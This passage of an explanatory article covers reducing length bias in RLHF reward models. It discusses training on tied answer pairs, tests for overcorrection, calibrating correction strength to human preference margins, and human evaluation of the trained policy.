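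Accuracy alone can also mislead. When the researchers continued training an existing model with all the ties instead of starting again, its accuracy on data with no diamond correlation rose from 71.1% to 81.7%, but the average squared margin also rose, from 20.7 to 24.7.

#### Who decides that two answers are equal

Training a reward model on ties, which are pairs of answers labeled equally good, guards against a reversed bias but can still remove a difference that people value. The effect depends on how developers choose the pairs. If they pad an answer with empty sentences and label the two versions equal, the model learns to ignore padding, but if they add useful examples instead, it learns to ignore useful examples.

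A commenter on the post raised the related concern that people who judge whether two answers are equally good may be misled by the same features as the people who vote. The researchers reply that careful judgments can still reduce the reward model's reliance on features that fool only hasty judges. They add that ties can also reduce reliance on features nobody has listed, as long as some of the tied answers differ in them.

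Their language model experiments all use artificial features, and results on more natural tasks are less encouraging. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made models worse at translation and summarisation. Two variants of DPO that give ties their own probability avoided this loss. A developer should therefore check task performance as well as bias after adding ties.

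### Checks before and after training

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) trains reward models on two kinds of generated pairs, those with similar content but different lengths and those with different content but similar lengths. These pairs would also make a good test for overcorrection. If a corrected model tends to score the shorter response higher in the first kind, it is biased against length. If its accuracy drops on the second kind, the correction has damaged its ability to judge content.

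When problems have known solutions, the test should also pad the correct and wrong solutions separately. Padding only the correct solution, as in the GSM8K experiment, can't separate a penalty on length from other effects of padding, such as making a correct solution harder to recognise. If padding the wrong solution raises accuracy by about as much as padding the correct one lowers it, the likely cause is that the reward model penalises length.

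Developers should set the strength of the correction to match human preferences. Suppose a reward model scores the long version of an answer 0.9 points above the short one without correction and 0.1 points below it at full strength, while 55% of people prefer the long version, which corresponds to a margin of 0.2. Projection at the last layer changes a linear reward in proportion to its strength, so a strength of 0.7 would give that margin. The developer should then repeat the comparison on other kinds of prompts, because a strength that suits chat may be wrong for mathematics.

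Votes can't make this estimate precise enough to rule out problems in training. At β = 0.1, a leftover margin above 0.07 changes the odds by more than a factor of 2. A margin of 0.07 is the difference between a 50% and a 51.7% chance of winning, and measuring preferences that precisely takes more than 3,000 votes for each feature.

Developers therefore need people to judge the trained policy model, especially since Bai and colleagues found that rewards and human ratings diverge during training. An automatic test of instruction following, like the one used for CHARM, would not reveal that answers had become too terse or too plain. People could compare answers from policy models trained with the corrected and original rewards, using separate sets of prompts that call for detail and for brevity. If they prefer the corrected model when a prompt calls for brevity but the original model when it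 calls for detail, weakening the correction for all prompts would improve the detailed answers but worsen the brief ones, so the correction has to depend on the prompt.
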